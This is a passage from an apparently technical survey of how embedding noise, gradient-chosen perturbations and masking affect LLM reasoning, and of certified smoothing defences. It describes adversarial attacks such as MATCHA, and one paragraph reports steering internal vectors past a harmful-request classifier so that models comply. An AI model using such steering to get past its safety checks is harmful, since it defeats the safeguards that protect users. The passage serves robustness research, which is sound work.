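*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* includes the rounding test, run with Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks such as sorting news by topic and writing headlines. A single gradient step, limited to a length of 0.1 for the whole input, moved token vectors by an average of 0.0013 to 0.0075, depending on the task. No token rounded to a different one. In the closest case, the disturbed vector's cosine similarity was 0.073 higher with its own token than with the next closest token.

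That margin shows that some real tokens have much closer neighbours than "packs" and "bundles" in the example, with cosines of up to about 0.93. At unit length, such a neighbour would be only 0.38 away, but noise with σ = 0.0156 would still need 12 standard deviations to cross the midpoint. The test covered only very small changes, and the gradient step aimed to raise the model's error, not to reach another word. Performance could also drop when the tokens stayed intact. The model's average score fell from 55.2 to 37.5 over five attacks, three of them based on embedding gradients.

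Size and direction matter for word swaps too. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in Wikipedia text with either WordNet synonyms or random words and compared GPT-2's continuations with the original ones, on a scale from 0 for identical text to 1 for completely different text. At a replacement rate of 5%, synonyms scored 0.13 and random words 0.21. At 30%, the scores were 0.42 and 0.57. Synonyms may have changed the output less partly because their embeddings are usually closer to the original word's. But synonyms also make more sense in the sentence, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

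Random changes can be mild even when they replace whole words. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), a BERT model classified film reviews as positive or negative. For 89.9% of the reviews, a search found a set of word swaps that changed the classification. Yet for 90.66% of the reviews, randomly chosen swaps left it unchanged more than nine times out of ten. Harmful combinations of swaps therefore existed for most reviews but were usually rare among the possible combinations. This result may not carry over to word problems, where a necessary word such as "third" may appear only once, because a review contains many clues to its tone.

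### Noise and close decisions

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about noise and written reasoning steps. Their method starts with a finished response and adds noise to the embeddings of every token in the question and the response. For each token *x*ₜ in the response, they compute a sensitivity score,

*S*(*x*ₜ) = Var[log Pr(*x*ₜ | *H* + ε)],

where *H* stands for the embeddings of all the tokens before *x*ₜ, and ε is Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001. They estimate the variance from 20 random draws. For small noise it is about σ²‖*g*‖², the square of the typical change given above.

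In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B tracks football players who trade positions. The model correctly writes that Alice is the right midfielder and that Alice then trades positions with Claire, the goalkeeper. It goes on to write that Claire is now *left* midfielder, which is wrong. These are the probabilities of some of the possible tokens at that point and at the beginning of the concluding sentence:

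| Token | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| "left" (wrong) | 0.773 | 0.696 |
| "right" (correct) | 0.222 | 0.295 |
| "At", opening the last sentence | 0.252 | 0.248 |
| "After", an alternative opening | 0.222 | 0.219 |

The log-probability of "left" fell by 0.105 and that of "At" by 0.016, although "At" had looked much less certain beforehand. Noise affects a doubtful inference but hardly affects a choice between equivalent openings. Here it made the correct position more likely.

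"Left" was still the most probable token, though. Wen and colleagues derive an approximation for the chance that noise lowers a token's log-probability by at least *c*:

Φ(−*c* / √*S*),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given value. Suppose that √*S* for "left" were 0.105, the size of the fall in the example. Its probability would have to drop below about one half for "right" to overtake it, which means a fall of 0.44 in the log-probability. The chance of that is about 1 in 60,000. If σ were twice as large, it would be about 1 in 50, and at five times the size about 1 in 5, though the approximation becomes less reliable as noise grows. A model can thus be almost unaffected by noise at one level and often go wrong at a level only a few times higher.

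To test whether the score finds mistakes, they collected 600 responses with at least one wrong step from each of three models, 300 on MATH and 300 on logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response. In a human check of 180 responses, the agreement rate was 93.9%. The table shows how often each method ranked the marked sentence among the 10% most uncertain. The gradient column uses the one-step search described earlier.

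| Problems and model | Random noise | Gradient step | Best other method | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 45% | 27% | 19% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 31% | 34% | 28% | 16% |
| Logic, Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 42% | 29% | 21% |
| Logic, Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 40% | 31% | 27% |
| Logic, Mistral 7B | 28% | 35% | 25% | 15% |

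Random noise beat every other method in all six cases, but its lead was only 2 to 7 points in every case except the first, and each figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. On graduate-level science questions, it found 26% of the first errors for gpt-oss-20b and 29% for Qwen3.5 27B, while the best alternative found 23% and 30%. The noise-based score is also worse than a method based on repeated sampling at finding false claims in biographies. When a model is confidently wrong about a fact, there is no close decision for noise to expose.

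### Is the disturbed reasoning still coherent?

Wen and colleagues also state that small noise "does not disrupt reasoning coherence". They need this to be true because a drop in a token's probability would mean little if the noise had turned the preceding text into nonsense. As evidence, they give examples of the model continuing from several points with the noise in place. The continuations are fluent and stay on the problem. In the football example, the model ends with Claire as left midfielder after "left" and as right midfielder after "right", so each continuation follows from its own premise.

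They don't report how often the model solves a problem with the noise added. The localisation scores don't measure this either, because they are computed from the probabilities of a response that the model had already written without noise. The claim is plausible at σ = 0.001, which they chose to be small. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Mistral 7B, that noise has a length of about 0.064 per token.

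Coherence can be measured on a large scale. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* counts an answer as broken if it is at most one character long, if more than half of its five-word sequences are repeats, or if fewer than 30% of its characters are letters or digits. It counts an answer as on topic if at least 15% of the important words in the request appear near the answer's beginning. But a fluent solution with a wrong subtraction would pass all these checks. To test the argument about reasoning, someone would have to regenerate whole solutions under noise and mark the answers.

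### How accuracy falls as noise grows

The nearest available measurements come from latent reasoning, in which a model's intermediate steps are vectors and not written words. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) adds noise of increasing size to this process in two models:

| σ | GPT-2 accuracy | LLaMA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.9% | 53.9% |
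| 1 | 39.2% | 53.6% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 52.3% |
| 4 | – | 43.8% |
| 8 | – | 32.6% |

As the noise increases, accuracy barely changes at first and then falls quickly. The drop comes at a different noise level in each model, as one would expect if their vectors have different lengths or their decisions have different margins. Noise that started later did less harm. With σ = 2, GPT-2's accuracy was 32.1% when the first few steps had no noise.

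*NoisyCoconut* (2026) measures noise as a share of the length of the model's internal vectors. When the noise was 20% as long as those vectors, accuracy stayed within 2% to 5% of normal. With more noise, accuracy fell steeply, eventually to about the level of guessing, and it followed the same S-shaped curve in every model tested.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains the flat part in terms of margins. Suppose the correct token's score exceeds its rival's by Δ. Noise in the earlier steps adds a random error to this difference, with standard deviation *s* proportional to σ. The model still picks the correct token as long as the error is smaller than Δ, which has probability Φ(Δ / *s*). While *s* is much smaller than Δ, this probability is almost 1 and more noise hardly lowers it. The calculation for "left" and "right" works the same way.

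These curves come from latent reasoning, which never turns its steps into words and so can't discard a small error by writing the correct token anyway. An ordinary chain of thought can, so in that respect it should tolerate more noise. But the noise in these curves was in the intermediate steps, so the question stayed intact. Noise on the question's embeddings stays there throughout the solution, which could make it more harmful.

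### Inserting random vectors

Noise can also enter the input without changing any word's embedding, which leaves every cue in the question intact. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) inserts 10 to 20 random vectors into the prompt as if they were extra tokens. Each number in these vectors comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the model's embedding table, so the vectors are about as long as real embeddings but carry no meaning.

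The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one random draw. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each problem accounts for 3.3 points.

| Model and prompt format | Position of the vectors | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | start | −7.2 | −9.4 | −3.3 |
| | end | −2.8 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | start | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| | end | +0.2 | +0.2 | +3.3 |
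| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain text | start | −0.6 | +0.2 | +10.0 |
| | end | −16.6 | −30.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat format | start | +7.0 | −1.9 | −20.0 |
| | end | +18.2 | +17.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, chat format | start | +29.0 | +29.6 | +6.7 |
| | end | +16.6 | +13.2 | 0.0 |

The large gains are less impressive than they look because they occur when a model that never learned a chat format receives its questions in that format, which lowers its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.2% on GSM8K with plain text and 58.3% with the chat format. Adding random vectors to the chat format raised this to 76.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The researchers also picked the number of vectors separately for each model and benchmark, which favours good results.

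For the models trained to follow instructions, vectors at the end of the question did little harm on GSM8K. The losses elsewhere seem to depend on what the vectors displace. At the start of Llama's prompt, they come before the marker that normally opens every text. At the end of a plain-text prompt, they are the last input before the answer, whereas in a chat format several ordinary tokens follow them. Both explanations fit the pattern, but neither has been tested separately.

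*From Noise to Diversity* also accounts for why the vectors often do little lasting damage. If there are *L* random vectors and *n* ordinary tokens, the random vectors receive a share of a head's attention equal to

*L* / (*L* + *n*eᵍ),

where *g* measures how much higher the ordinary tokens score on average. Take 20 random vectors, a question of 30 tokens, and *g* = 0. The random vectors get 40% of the attention when the model begins its answer, but only 6% after it has written 300 tokens. Their influence is strongest on the opening words and then fades. Noise added to the words themselves doesn't fade in this way.

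With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the random vectors substantially reordered the candidates for the first token, but accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 73.3% over 16 draws, close to its normal level. Different draws also led to different solutions. Given 16 tries at each of the 30 AIME24 problems, the model solved 11 at least once with fresh random vectors on every try, compared with 6 without them. Random vectors can therefore change a chain of thought without making it worse.

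The 30-point loss on GSM8K shows that keeping the words intact isn't always enough to preserve accuracy. Random vectors in the wrong place stopped the model from using the question's numbers, operations and repeated nouns, even though these were all still present and their embeddings hadn't changed.

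## When changes to embeddings break reasoning too

Random noise added to the embeddings does little harm partly because its direction isn't chosen to cause errors. Someone who can compute the model's gradients can choose such a direction, and then a change far too small to turn any word into another may break the reasoning.

### Changes chosen with gradients

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* uses an attack called MATCHA, which searches for wrong reasoning behind a right answer and has an embedding version and a token version. The model must write its answer before its reasoning, so a wrong step can't change the answer. It must therefore answer without working the problem out first, and accuracy on GSM8K is only 10% to 25%. The attack uses only the problems that a model gets right this way, which for Llama 3 8B is about 212 of 1,319.

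The embedding version takes five of the clipped gradient steps described earlier. Each number in an embedding vector can change by at most ε, which is 0.005 on GSM8K, 0.02 on SingleEq (one-step arithmetic problems) and 0.03 on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge). Within these limits, every vector still maps to its original token.

The token version inserts random tokens into the question, one for every five already there, and then uses gradients to replace some of the inserted tokens. The original tokens all stay, so this isn't word substitution, but an insertion can split a number. In one example, "48 doughnuts" became "4 preferred8 doughnuts", and Mistral 7B then reasoned about boxes of 4. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that typing errors do the most harm when they occur in a number.

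Each cell below gives the figure for the token version first, then the figure for the embedding version. All figures are percentages of the problems that the model originally answered correctly. On the remaining problems, the answer itself became wrong.

| Model | SingleEq, all still right | SingleEq, only reasoning wrong | GSM8K, all still right | GSM8K, only reasoning wrong | StrategyQA, all still right | StrategyQA, only reasoning wrong |
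|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 / 24.9 | 10.2 / 5.1 | 39.0 / 41.8 | 14.7 / 10.8 | 60.3 / 21.2 | 16.2 / 29.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3 / 88.3 | 3.6 / 0.0 | 22.5 / 63.6 | 17.9 / 18.5 | 59.1 / 79.7 | 14.1 / 2.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.9 / 70.6 | 8.1 / 2.2 | 13.8 / 54.6 | 12.3 / 13.1 | 63.2 / 77.2 | 13.4 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.0 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 0.5 | 38.5 / 46.8 | 4.0 / 1.8 | 67.9 / 18.3 | 4.9 / 24.0 |
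| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 54.8 / 20.6 | 5.2 / 6.1 | 28.3 / 59.3 | 9.1 / 6.4 | 43.4 / 10.0 | 18.9 / 33.1 |

Embedding changes can do severe damage. On SingleEq, they left Qwen2.5 with both the right answer and the right reasoning on only 1.9% of problems, although every word was still recognisable. The argument's fourth premise held, but its conclusion failed because it wrongly assumed that a small shift in a vector changes the network's response only slightly.

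On GSM8K, the embedding version left more problems intact than the token version in all five models. This gives only limited support to the idea that embedding changes are gentler, because the comparison is uneven. The limit on the size of embedding changes was a quarter of the one used on SingleEq. The token version also had more chances to cause a failure, because its program generates a new answer after the insertion and after each of five rounds of replacement, stopping at the first failure. In the published pseudocode, the embedding version generates an answer only once.

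*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* suggests that training for accuracy makes models more sensitive to embedding changes, since Mistral and Zephyr were less accurate and more resistant. But Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, so the two are close to a single case. Their resistance may come from shared embeddings on which a given ε has little effect.

The success rates for wrong reasoning are less certain than those for wrong answers, because they rely on GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments of the reasoning, which matched those of human reviewers only about 80% of the time. One example listed as a success shows the opposite of what the attack is meant to do. Llama 3 8B gave 15 as the answer to a problem about puppies, then calculated the correct answer, 12, several times.

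In the token version, *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* found that 49.1% of GSM8K problems stayed intact for Llama 3 8B after random insertions, compared with 39.0% after the gradient search, so random insertions were enough to cause most of the damage. The paper's results for the embedding version include no matching test with random noise, so they don't show how much the direction of the embedding change contributed.

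Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that the direction of a change matters. Their random noise had σ = 0.001, while their gradient step moved each number by only 0.0001. The gradient step was a tenth as long, yet it was better at exposing wrong reasoning steps in all six comparisons on MATH and logic problems. By the earlier estimate, random noise changes the log-probability of the whole response by about σ‖*g*‖. If the entries of *g* are roughly normally distributed, a gradient step that moves every number by α changes the log-probability by about 0.8α√*N* ‖*g*‖. With 300 tokens of 4,096 dimensions each, √*N* is about 1,100, so the gradient step changes the log-probability nearly 90 times as much as the noise does.

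Training can also produce vectors that harm reasoning even when random vectors in the same positions do not. *From Noise to Diversity* includes tests of TTSV, which places 20 trained vectors at the start of the prompt. With these vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved 72.3% of MATH-500, and with random vectors in their place it solved 75.1%. When the researchers kept the number and position of the vectors the same but trained them with a learning rate 1,000 times higher, accuracy dropped to 4.2% on MATH-500 and from 84.1% to 2.6% on GSM8K. Such a high learning rate can make vectors much longer, though, so their size may have mattered as much as their direction.

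### Where accuracy begins to fall

The curves for random noise in latent reasoning were flat at first and then fell steeply. The fall seems to start much earlier when the changes are chosen using gradients. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* tested Llama 3 8B with ε from 0.005 to 0.05, and the share of wrong answers rose with ε. Even at 0.005, 47% of the GSM8K answers were wrong, so any flat part of the curve lies below ε = 0.005.

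These sizes aren't directly comparable with the noise levels in the earlier curves, because ε limits the change to the question's embeddings, while that noise was in the latent steps. The answer-first format probably also makes the fall start early. A model that answers "16" without working it out may assign "18" almost the same probability, so a small change could switch the answer.

Margins also vary within a single correct solution. Wen and colleagues collected responses in which every step was right but the model often reached different answers when it tried again. They took the 10% of steps that each method ranked most uncertain, had the model rewrite each step ten times, and recorded the highest error rate among those steps. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, this rate averaged 31% for steps chosen with the gradient method, 27% with random noise and 22% with the lowest token probability. A chain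 that looks sound can therefore contain a step that a small disturbance would make wrong, even when noise hardly affects the other steps.

Models with the same architecture can tolerate different amounts of noise in their embeddings, depending on how they were trained. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) compares models trained to predict every token of a text with models trained to predict only critical tokens, such as the answer. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of both. The models trained on every token stayed more accurate as the noise grew, while the others lost much of their accuracy. The results held on an artificial task and on two sets of logic problems.

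Training with added noise may also help. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models while adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 to selected layers. Some settings did better on maths than ordinary fine-tuning, but others didn't, and when many settings are tried, a few will do better by luck. These gains also don't show that the resulting model tolerates noise in its input.

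### Noise in the vectors that carry the reasoning

Noise in the question's embeddings affects the model's input, but in latent reasoning, noise can also affect the model's intermediate results. In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to predict a vector for the whole next sentence of a solution instead of the next token. The model can then feed the predicted vector straight back in, or it can decode the vector into a written sentence and encode that sentence as a new vector.

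They added Gaussian noise to these vectors with 50% probability. Accuracy fell faster on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On both, noise reduced accuracy less when the model decoded each step into words.

The same advantage sometimes appears without added noise because the model's predictions are never exact. Hwang and colleagues tried several kinds of sentence vector, including "semantic" vectors, which store a sentence so that a decoder can reproduce it, and "contextual" vectors, which store what is needed to predict the next sentence.

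| Kind of vector | GSM8K, vectors only | GSM8K, decoded | CommonsenseQA, vectors only | CommonsenseQA, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 29.6% | 38.9% | 27.5% | 28.5% |
| Semantic input, contextual output | 29.3% | 40.3% | 33.6% | 34.9% |
| Contextual | 37.4% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| Contextual, kept close to semantic | 38.3% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 40.3% |

Decoding added 9 to 11 points on GSM8K for the first two kinds, but only about 1 point on CommonsenseQA. The noise test used the last kind, for which decoding made little difference on GSM8K without noise. A worse start therefore doesn't fully explain why the vectors-only version declined faster.

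Arithmetic needs exact values. If a step should give 24 and the vector drifts towards 25, every later calculation is wrong. A step in an everyday argument can drift from "fishing is fun" to "people enjoy fishing" and still support the same answer.

Decoding a vector into text removes small errors because the text can't represent them. If the vector for "4 × 6 = 24" is slightly off, the decoder will usually still write "4 × 6 = 24", and encoding that sentence again gives a vector without the error. An ordinary chain of thought decodes and re-encodes in this way at every token.

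Suppose each step adds a random error with standard deviation *s*, and a result changes when the error towards a rival result exceeds 3*s*. A single step then fails 0.13% of the time.

- If the model writes every step out, the chance of at least one wrong sentence in nine steps is 1.2%.
- If it passes the vectors on and the errors neither grow nor shrink, they add up to a standard deviation of √9 · *s* = 3*s*. The ninth vector is then past the threshold 16% of the time.
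- If each step also halves the error it receives, the standard deviation never exceeds 1.15*s*, and the chance is about 0.5%.

A model therefore doesn't need words if it has learned in training to shrink errors (the condition γ < 1 in the theory of Wang and colleagues). Writing steps also stops helping when the noise is large relative to the threshold. With the threshold at *s* instead of 3*s*, 79% of the written chains contain a wrong sentence, but only 37% of the ninth vectors are past the threshold. This is because a wrong sentence stays in the text, whereas errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the vectors.

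Without extra training, a model can reason with only some vectors that aren't word embeddings. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) let models reason with mixtures of word embeddings. If the model gives token *k* the probability *p*ₖ, the next input is Σ *p*ₖ*E*ₖ, where *E*ₖ is that token's embedding. They compared this with two cruder choices of input on QwQ-32B, using AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

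| Input at each reasoning step | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One word, as in an ordinary chain | 76.88% | 62.00% |
| Mixture weighted by probability, with early stopping | 83.33% | 62.72% |
| The same mixture without early stopping | 73.33% | 56.98% |
| Plain average of the five likeliest words | 6.66% | 7.49% |
| The network's own last internal vector | 0% | 0% |

The first three results on AIME differ by only a few problems. In the last two, the model broke down completely, typically writing until it reached the length limit. If "24" has a probability of 98%, the weighted mixture is almost exactly the embedding of "24", but the plain average gives "24" the same weight as each of the four other candidates. In an example from Zhang, He and colleagues, the mixtures were close to a single token during exact calculation and more evenly spread where the model could phrase or order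 the solution in several ways. The method therefore blends tokens mainly where the exact token matters less.

### Vectors that hardly affect the answer

In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that even heavy noise barely reduced their model's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The model, built on Qwen3 8B, produces 64 vectors before it writes a program, and they added the noise to these vectors. A normalizing flow, a network that can assign an exact probability to any vector, lets the model sample the vectors one after another, much as it samples words.

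| | No noise | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the tests | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Programs with exactly the original text | 97.3% | 27.8% |
| Cosine between original and noisy vectors | 1.000 | 0.116 |

They conclude that the space of vectors is locally smooth, and they added a little noise to the vectors during training. But noise with σ = 3 is too large to count as a local change. If the noise is at right angles to a vector and *r* times as long, the cosine between the original and the noisy vector is 1/√(1 + *r*²). A cosine of 0.116 gives *r* ≈ 8.6, so very little of the original vectors remained.

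More likely, the curve is flat at that level because the model can write most of these programs from the question alone, which had no noise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the 64 vectors, reached 84.6% on HumanEval, and the full method reached 85.8%, so the vectors added little accuracy that noise could remove. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, the difference was much larger (63.3% versus 83.9%), so a noise test there would be more informative.

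The change in the programs' text shows that the vectors influence which program the model writes. At σ = 3, in about 11% of comparisons between two programs for the same task, one passed and the other failed. Losses on some tasks must have largely offset gains on others.

Replacing the vectors with those from a different problem tests more directly whether the answer depends on them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with Coconut, a form of latent reasoning that feeds the network's last internal vector back in as the next input. They trained four models to use either five such vectors or a written chain of thought. They then gave each MMLU question the reasoning from another question.

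| Model | Written chain, accuracy | Coconut, accuracy | Written chain, answers changed | Coconut, answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. A written chain about the wrong question reduced two of the models to about that level, even though the right question was still in front of them. The swapped vectors made almost no difference to accuracy. (The starting figure of 75.2% for Llama 2 is the same as Qwen's and may be a copying error.)

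Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tried changes in a chosen direction. They trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal vectors, then shifted the vectors just enough for the classifier to stop recognising the requests. An attempt succeeded if the model then complied with the request. For Llama 3, 50% of attempts succeeded when they shifted the vectors of the written chain, and 5% when they shifted the Coconut vectors. The rates for Llama 2 were 58% and 0%, while those for Qwen2.5 were similar, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

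Changing these vectors has little effect because the answer barely depends on them. Part of the contrast with written chains may come from length, since a written chain usually has far more than five tokens. MMLU also tests recall more than calculation, so the models may have had little use for intermediate results. But in the GPT-2 model from *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, strong noise in the latent steps more than halved accuracy, so its answers did depend on those steps.

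A flat curve can therefore mean either that the network corrects small errors or that it ignores the disturbed vectors. Swapping the vectors between problems can show which is true. If the swap ruins the answers but noise doesn't, the model uses the vectors and tolerates the noise.

### What remains of the claim

Continuous changes to embeddings can also break reasoning. But random noise that is small for the model in question should usually do less harm than replacing a word that the solution needs, provided the model writes its steps in words. Random noise is the relevant case for a defence, because the operator draws the noise and an attacker who can only send text can't directly choose its direction. The noise still has to be small, and noise strong enough to stop attacks may also make a model worse at following instructions.

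The studies of latent reasoning support this claim only indirectly, because they didn't add noise to the question. Noise in the question remains throughout the solution, and decoding the steps into words doesn't remove it. Adding the same noise to one model's embeddings of GSM8K questions, and separately to its embeddings of the written steps, would show which does more harm.

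## Randomised defences: hiding words compared with adding noise

Noise that is too weak to harm reasoning may also be too weak to stop an attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to calculate the protection that a given amount of noise guarantees. In randomised smoothing, the model processes many randomly altered copies of an input, and the most common answer is used. If enough copies agree, no change to the input up to a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter that answer. They worked on images. For text, a defender can create the copies by hiding words or by adding noise to the embeddings, and each method has its own guarantee.

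The vote also offsets some of the harm from the noise. If a model solves the pens problem on 70% of its disturbed copies, a vote over 11 copies is right at least 92% of the time. But this works only if most copies still contain the facts the model needs. If most of them lack "a third", drawing more copies won't help.

### The guarantee from hiding words

A guarantee against even one changed word would be useful, because a search can often find a single word that makes a model fail. Levine and Feizi (2019) derived a similar guarantee against changed pixels in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, using copies of an image that keep a few random pixels and blank out the rest. For a text of *n* words, of which an attacker has changed *d*, each copy keeps *s* words and replaces the others with a neutral marker.

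1. The defender can choose the words to keep in C(*n*, *s*) equally likely ways, where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to pick *s* items from *n*.
2. In C(*n* − *d*, *s*) of these, the copy keeps none of the changed words. The original text and the altered text then produce the same copy, so the model gives the same answer.
3. The answers can therefore differ only in the remaining share of copies, Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*).
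4. An answer that wins a share *p* of the votes on the original text wins at least *p* − Δ on the altered one. With two possible answers, it keeps its majority if *p* − Δ > 0.5.

If each copy of a 20-word text keeps 6 words, it omits a given changed word with probability 14/20. Δ is then 0.30, and the answer needs more than 80% of the votes. With two changed words, the probability of omitting both is (14/20) × (13/19) = 0.48, so Δ is 0.52 and even a unanimous vote can't certify the answer. To certify it against two changes, the defender can keep at most 5 words per copy, and with 5 the answer needs about 95% of the votes.

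| Words kept out of 20 | Majority needed, one changed word | Two changed words | Three changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 9 | 0.95 | impossible | impossible |
| 6 | 0.80 | impossible | impossible |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | impossible |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

For one changed word, Δ is *s*/*n*, so the defender always has to hide more than half the text. In a long text, the defender has to hide about 71% of the words if two are changed, and about 87% if five are.

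Some inputs remain recognisable when most of their content is hidden. Levine and Feizi kept only 45 of the 784 pixels in pictures of handwritten digits and still classified 96.7% of them correctly. For at least half the pictures, they could guarantee the result against any change to 8 pixels. Many pixels show a digit's shape, but the pens problem gives each quantity only once. The problem has 24 words, so guaranteeing the answer against a change to one word means keeping at most 11. The chance that "6", "4" and "third" are all among those 11 is 8%, while the guarantee requires 96% of the copies to give the same answer. Having many possible answers doesn't make this easier, because the leading answer then has to beat the runner-up by more than 2Δ.

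The guarantee also covers any replacement, even one that changes the correct answer, such as turning "4 packs" into "5 packs". Ana then buys 30 pens, gives away 10 and has 20 left, but a smoothed model with a certified radius of one word on the original problem would still answer 16. No method that solves both versions correctly can have a certified radius above zero on either. A useful guarantee for arithmetic would have to cover only replacements that preserve the answer, but Δ depends on the number of changed words, not their meaning.

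When a defender has to remove information, a visible gap works better than a plausible substitute. Levine and Feizi compared blanking out pixels with another team's method, which replaces them with random values. Blanks doubled the typical certified radius on the digits, from 4 pixels to 8. On photographs, they raised it from 1 to 16, although the other team counted each colour channel as a separate pixel. A model can ignore a blank, but it can't tell a random pixel from a real one. The same probably applies to words. With a gap before "of the pens", a model can tell that something is missing, but it could mistake "a part of the pens" for the original wording.

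### What hiding words does to accuracy

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted the method to text and called the result RanMASK. They trained classifiers on texts with hidden words and tested them on AG News, which contains news reports to sort by topic, and SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative. In the table, "certified words" means the number of changed words that they report the classifier can withstand on at least half the texts.

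| Share of words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News certified words | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | – | 92.4% | 1 |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A classifier that sorts news reports by topic loses little accuracy when 90% of the words are hidden, because many words in a report point to the same topic. On SST-2, a sentiment task, hiding that many words makes accuracy no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain that a sentence's sentiment often depends on a few words. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence and each copy hides 90% of the words, most copies will hide "love".

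The certified numbers appear to be one too high. With 20% of the words hidden, Δ for a single changed word is 0.8, so the guarantee can't hold even if all the copies agree, yet the table lists one certified word. This happens because the procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe raises the number of changed words until the guarantee fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. The best results should therefore be four words on AG News and one on SST-2. *MaskPure* (2024), which fills in the hidden words and follows a similar procedure, lists one certified word with only 10% of the text hidden. Its certified numbers on AG News are the same as RanMASK's at every hiding rate the two have in common.

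Another weakness of RanMASK's guarantee is that it relies on an estimate suited to randomly chosen positions, and an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. When a copy keeps a changed word, the attack can remove a correct vote only if the model gave the right answer on the matching copy of the original, which it may not have done. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace Δ with βΔ, where β is the probability that the model gives the right answer on copies of the original that keep at least one of the attacked positions. They set β equal to *p* because the two are close when the positions are random.

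Suppose that each copy keeps 6 of 20 words and that *p* is 0.75. With β = *p*, the remaining share of votes is 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.525, which seems safe. But if the model is always right when it sees one particular word, β for that word is 1, and an attacker who changes it can reduce the share to 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, which is no longer a majority. This text would not have met the original condition for certification, which uses the full Δ.

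### Filling the gaps

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents SelfDenoise, a method that tries to recover the lost accuracy by having the language model fill the gaps before it answers. When more than about 60% of the words are hidden, SelfDenoise deletes the gap markers instead, because a sentence with guessed words may mean something different from the original.

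They tested it with Alpaca, a model from 2023, and compared it with SAFER, an older defence that replaces random words with synonyms.

| Defence | SST-2, no attack | SST-2, under attack | AG News, no attack | AG News, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| SAFER (synonyms) | 85.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% | 53.0% |
| RanMASK (gaps) | 84.0% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 53.0% |
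| SelfDenoise (filled gaps) | 90.0% | 55.5% | 84.0% | 66.0% |

Random synonyms and gaps reduced accuracy on unattacked text by nearly the same amount, and filling the gaps restored most of the lost accuracy. Filling works when the remaining words limit what could be missing. But if the original text was "packs of 6", 10 fits the gap in "packs of ___" just as well, and a model that fills in 10 will solve the wrong problem.

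Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, were, to their knowledge, the first to apply this kind of certification to mathematical word problems. Their method, published at the AAAI conference, has four stages:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the program deletes the less important ones.
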